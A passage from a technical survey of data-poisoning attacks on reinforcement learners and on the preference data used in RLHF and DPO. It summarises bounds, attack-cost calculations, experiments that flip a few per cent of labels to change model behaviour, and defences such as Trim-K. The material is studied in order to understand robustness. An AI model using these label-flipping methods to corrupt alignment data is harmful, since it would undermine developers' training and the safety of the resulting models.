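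CTRL finds somewhat different features each time it runs, so the same task can have a positive margin in one run and a negative margin in another. The researchers repeated the training, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of each task. They ran the full-knowledge attack on each version for up to 20,000 episodes and checked whether the total change to the rewards grew more slowly than in the first 500 episodes and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of versions in which the result matched the prediction.

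| Task | Attackable: cost slowed | Attackable: target behaviour | Robust: cost did not slow | Robust: no target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The sign of the margin clearly predicts what happens to this attack, but both checks are crude. To test whether the cost is sublinear, the researchers fit a straight line to the first 500 episodes and see whether the later totals lie mostly below it. An attack that changed the rewards by 1 per episode for the first 500 episodes and by 0.9 after that would pass, although its cost is linear. After 20,000 episodes its total would be 18,050, compared with 20,000 on the fitted line.

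In the robust versions, the behaviour check can have the opposite problem and count a failure to learn as resistance. A Pendulum learner that learned nothing useful would also fail to hold the pendulum at 90 degrees. The 12% of robust MountainCar versions in which the car went left do not contradict the theory, because a negative margin rules out only attacks of cost o(T), and the experiment did not limit the total cost.

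In separate runs, with 20 trials for each class, the researchers compared their two attacks with an earlier one that Xu and Singh had designed for deep reinforcement learning. They plotted the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy, which quickly fell toward zero in attackable versions of Half-Cheetah but stayed large and unstable in robust versions. They measured this distance between the weights of the two neural networks because comparing the networks' outputs would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that this measure relies on similar weights producing similar behaviour. Two networks with very different weights can behave identically, for instance if one has the same hidden units in another order, so the behaviour check is better evidence.

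The attack without full knowledge also differed from the one in the theorem. For the first 5,000 steps, the attacker slightly changed the rewards according to how far the learner was from the target policy. The attacker then estimated the environment and solved the program. These runs therefore do not test the T^(3/4) bound or its conditions.

### How far the result depends on the features

In a further test, the researchers generated random linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps, and sorted them by margin. They added random noise to the reward parameters, solved the program again and recorded how often the sign of the margin stayed the same:

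| Noise level | Margin above 0.1 | Margin between −0.1 and 0.1 | Margin below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Small errors in the rewards therefore matter only near the boundary. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels.

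This sensitivity matters because CTRL has to learn the features. A policy for a continuous task such as Half-Cheetah visits a huge number of states, and its actions may cover nearly every direction in feature space. The attacker's freedom then depends on the few remaining directions, and a small error in the learned features can add or remove one.

The margin therefore depends on both the task and the set of learned features. An attacker may easily steer a learner that uses one representation of Half-Cheetah but fail against a learner that uses another representation of the same robot. A designer could in principle compute the margin for several representations and choose one that protects against the most harmful targets. But no theorem establishes how accurate a representation must be for its margin to hold for the original task.

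## 2022 to 2026: Corrupted preference labels

In all the work described so far, the learner receives a number after each action. Developers of language models often have no such number, because people find it hard to rate an answer on a fixed scale. Instead, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. A dishonest annotator, or an intruder who can edit the records, can flip this preference label. Work on this setting usually measures an attack by the number of labels flipped.

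### From comparisons to a policy

The standard account of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden reward r and sets

P(annotator prefers y to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

An answer that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of comparisons, one that leads by 1 wins 73%, and one that leads by 5 wins 99.3%.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the two main ways to train on these labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most likely. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference version of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. With the penalty, the best policy π is tied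 to the rewards by

r(y) − r(z) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(z)/π_ref(z)],

where π_ref is the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts π directly.

### Learners that choose what to compare

The dueling bandit is closely related to the linear bandit, but the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one won. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers a strong attacker that sees both arms and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip at most C labels in total. Regret adds up how far both arms fall short of the best arm, so it stops growing only when the learner compares the best arm with itself.

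Their learner, RCDB, uses the uncertainty weighting of He and colleagues, which gives less weight to feedback from unfamiliar directions. It fits the parameter by maximum likelihood instead of ridge regression, and the feature vector of a round is now the difference between the two arms' features. The regret is of order

(d√T + dC)/κ,

up to logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over all reward differences that the model permits. Di and colleagues prove that no learner can do better for every choice of σ.

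The factor 1/κ is new. Where the slope is κ, a lead of g changes the chance of winning by only about κg. An attacker can therefore hide the lead by flipping a fraction κg of the labels, and C flips are enough for about C/(κg) rounds. A learner that loses g in each of these rounds loses C/κ in total.

In the Bradley-Terry model this factor can be large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is about 0.105, so each flip counts about ten times. If they lie between −3 and 3, κ is about 0.0025, so each flip counts about 400 times. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that removes 1/κ from the √T term, because good arms have similar rewards and σ is steep when the difference in rewards is small. The factor remains in the corruption term because the attacker can save the flips for rounds where σ is nearly flat.

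A learner that doesn't know C faces the same √T limit as in linear bandits.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend the weighting to episodes with several steps. An annotator compares each episode with one fixed reference episode, and the learner tries to raise the average reward of its worst episodes, a share α of the total. Over K episodes, with known transitions, the regret is of order

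(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

When a learner optimises for the worst fifth of episodes rather than the plain average, the first term is about 2.2 times as large and the corruption term is five times as large. Flipped labels do more harm because the attacker can concentrate them on that fifth.

In a small simulation with 20 flipped labels in 6,000 episodes, Ni and Lai's learner had regret of 2,600 to 2,700 when it knew the transitions. The same learner without weights, which had to use much wider confidence sets, had about twice the regret. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes did better than either, but its confidence sets were no longer reliable. With 80 flipped labels, the true parameter fell outside them at some point in all ten runs.

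### Comparing the target with itself

These guarantees limit regret, but Di and colleagues do not examine when an attacker can make the learner settle on an arm of the attacker's choice. The three-step argument of Jun and colleagues answers that question for fixed arms, and the answer is worse for the learner than in an ordinary linear bandit.

In a linear bandit, some targets are protected because a learner that keeps playing the target keeps receiving its true reward. In a dueling bandit, a learner that has settled on the target compares it with itself, so each side wins with probability one half, regardless of the target's true reward. The attacker therefore doesn't have to match that reward and can use any permitted parameter that makes the target the best arm.

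In the earlier example, the arms were (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the true parameter was (1, 1) and the target was (0, 1). With numerical rewards, the attack margin was −1 and LinUCB resisted every small attack. With comparisons, the attacker can use the false parameter (0, −1), under which the target's reward is −1 and each other arm's is −2. The attacker makes the label follow this parameter whenever the learner compares any pair except the target with itself, which doesn't require knowing the true rewards. Each such round adds at least 1 to the learner's regret under the false rewards. If that regret is at most 10,000 over a million rounds, the attacker flips at most 10,000 labels.

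A fixed reference, as in Ni and Lai's protocol, changes this. Suppose the learner plays one arm per round and an annotator compares it with a standard option whose features are all zero. The target, which has reward 1, then wins 73% of its comparisons, and an attacker with o(T) flips cannot change that rate noticeably. The learner can again estimate the target's reward accurately, so the reasoning behind LinUCB's resistance should apply, although Ni and Lai do not study this attack.

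### Comparisons collected in advance

Many developers train on a fixed set of comparisons. As with the fixed logs studied by Ma, Sun and colleagues, the learner does no exploration for an attacker to exploit, and the amount of corruption needed grows in proportion to the dataset. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space and their mix stays the same as the dataset grows, an attacker who flips a share of the labels that shrinks toward zero cannot make the learner settle on different parameters. A useful analysis therefore measures how much harm a given share of false labels can do.

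Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study this question for linear MDPs. An attacker inspects the dataset and changes up to a share ε of the pairs, including the episodes themselves as well as the labels. In the basic method, the learner:

1. Starts with a guess at the reward parameters and keeps the share 1 − ε of the pairs that fit the guess best.
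2. Refits the parameters to those pairs, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.
3. Computes a policy for the resulting rewards, using an existing method that tolerates corrupted data.

When the data cover the features less evenly, the learner also builds a confidence set around its estimate and chooses a policy that does well even under unfavourable rewards in that set.

Some condition on coverage is necessary. If only 50 of 10,000 pairs compare a polite answer with a rude one, an attacker who controls 1% of the pairs can flip all 50, and no method can recover the true preference from the rest. Mandal and colleagues give error bounds under three such conditions. The table shows only how the bounds depend on ε when the dataset is large enough that random error is negligible.

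| Condition on the data | Error grows as | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compared episodes differ substantially in every feature direction | ε·e^√ln(1/ε) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| They differ in the directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| In addition, the data cover the target policy's average features well | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Here the target policy is the good policy the learner is compared with. Mandal and colleagues describe the first rate as nearly linear in ε, but at ε = 1% it is hardly better than √ε. The first bound also contains a factor of H³, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward per episode is at most 10, but the bound at ε = 1% is above 80 before constants. The bound is more informative when each answer counts as a single step.

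*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends these guarantees to multiple agents, and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) extends them to both RLHF and DPO when a system randomises labels to protect annotators' privacy. This randomisation can make an attack easier. If the system reverses each label with probability 25%, an answer that people prefer 55% of the time wins only 52.5% of the recorded comparisons. An attacker who acts after this step needs half as many flips to produce a tie as they would without randomisation.

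### How many labels an attack needs

Nika and colleagues calculate how many comparisons an attacker must add to install a target policy. Their attacker knows the environment and the learner, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, which is a strong assumption for real text. For DPO with no honest data, the number is about

λ · (distance between the target's parameters and the reference's)² / 0.28,

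where λ is the strength of a penalty on that distance. With λ = 1 and a distance of 2, 16 pairs are enough.

Honest data make the attack harder, but the theory doesn't establish exactly how much. The upper bound on the number of added pairs grows linearly with the size n of the existing dataset. The lower bound for DPO is the number above minus n, so it is uninformative once n reaches 16 in this example. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF does, but their proof relies on the same lower bound, so it applies only to small datasets or very distant targets.

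An annotator who can't add pairs can still flip labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for log-linear DPO, in which an answer's probability is proportional to e^(ψ·θ), with ψ the answer's known features and θ the parameters. Training moves θ until the gradient of the loss is zero. Let v be the preferred answer's features minus the other's, and let p be the probability that the current policy implies for the recorded preference. The pair contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient before a flip and βp·v after it, so the flip changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current θ.

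A flip therefore has a fixed effect on the gradient, which the attacker can calculate before training. To install parameters θ†, the attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to −g†, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. Features have length at most 1, so no flip moves the gradient by more than 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 50, the attacker needs at least 250 flips.

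Flips that move the gradient in different directions partly cancel, so a tighter bound is possible. If no flip moves the gradient by more than 1 and the cosine between any two flips' effects is at most 0.2 in absolute value, ten flips together move it by at most √(10 + 0.2 × 90) ≈ 5.3. If ‖g†‖ is larger than this, no ten flips can install θ† exactly. A smaller ‖g†‖ does not show that ten flips are enough. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact test for every dataset is unlikely. An attacker who wants one particular behaviour may also accept many values of θ, and the designer would have to rule out each of them.

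Yang and colleagues tested their two search methods on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They chose seven of 50 labels and defined the target as the result of flipping those seven. Both methods found the seven labels, and the resulting policy was a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. Because the setup guaranteed that a successful attack existed, the test shows that an attacker can find such a set of flips, but not how often one exists.

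### The cheapest set of flips

The problem becomes easy if the attacker can change labels by fractions, as when many annotators judge each pair. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the reward model is also linear in fixed features, a convex program gives the exact minimum cost of making it learn a given reward function.

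The program works because the trained model depends on the labels only through one weighted sum per feature. If the only feature is length, reversing one preference between answers that differ by 100 words changes the sum as much as reversing ten preferences between answers that differ by 10 words. When there are far more pairs than features, many sets of labels produce the same reward model, and the program finds the set that requires the fewest reversals. Adding features never reduces the number of reversals needed, because more sums have to match.

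For fixed preference data, this program is the closest counterpart to the attack margin, but it calculates how much the labels must change for an attack to succeed. It does not separate attackable datasets from robust ones, because an attacker with unlimited fractional changes can install any reward function the model can represent by giving every pair the label probabilities that function implies.

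When developers train a whole language model, its features change too, and the program no longer guarantees the minimum number of flips. Kusaka and colleagues tested it anyway with DPO on three models. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer, then used the program to look for a smaller set of flips. The datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 pairs, and HH-RLHF, with about 161,000.

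| Dataset | Model | Extra length, 5% of labels flipped | Labels flipped in the cheaper attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

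Five per cent of HH-RLHF is about 8,000 labels, which is a lot for one annotator but not for a compromised supplier of annotations. The reduction in flipped labels was larger on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts, but the attack with fewer flips also had less effect there. On a third dataset, which had fewer pairs than the models had features, there was no reduction. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and giving longer answers is a mild change in behaviour. The experiment does not show what share of labels an attacker would have to flip to make a current model behave harmfully.

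### Removing the most influential comparisons

The fixed effect of a flip also helps the defender. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It assumes the defender knows that the attacker flipped at most K labels, but not which ones. Trim-K removes the K pairs whose flips would move the gradient most and trains on the rest. The size of a flip's effect depends only on the two answers, so the attacker cannot change which pairs Trim-K removes by flipping labels. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the influential ones less weight.

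Suppose flipping a label changes a pair's gradient by 0.2 for 500 of 10,000 pairs and by at most 0.1 for the others. Under ordinary DPO, 500 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.010. After Trim-K removes the 500 most influential pairs, 500 flips among the rest can shift it by up to about 0.005. But removing honest data can also shift the gradient, by up to 0.015 according to the paper's formula, so the guaranteed bound with Trim-K is about 0.020, compared with 0.010 without a defence.

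The explicit bound for Trim-K is never smaller than the one the same calculation gives for ordinary DPO. The defence helps only if the removed pairs would have affected the model in roughly the same way as the pairs that remain. That is doubtful when the most influential comparisons are also the most informative, such as those between a helpful answer and a dangerous one.
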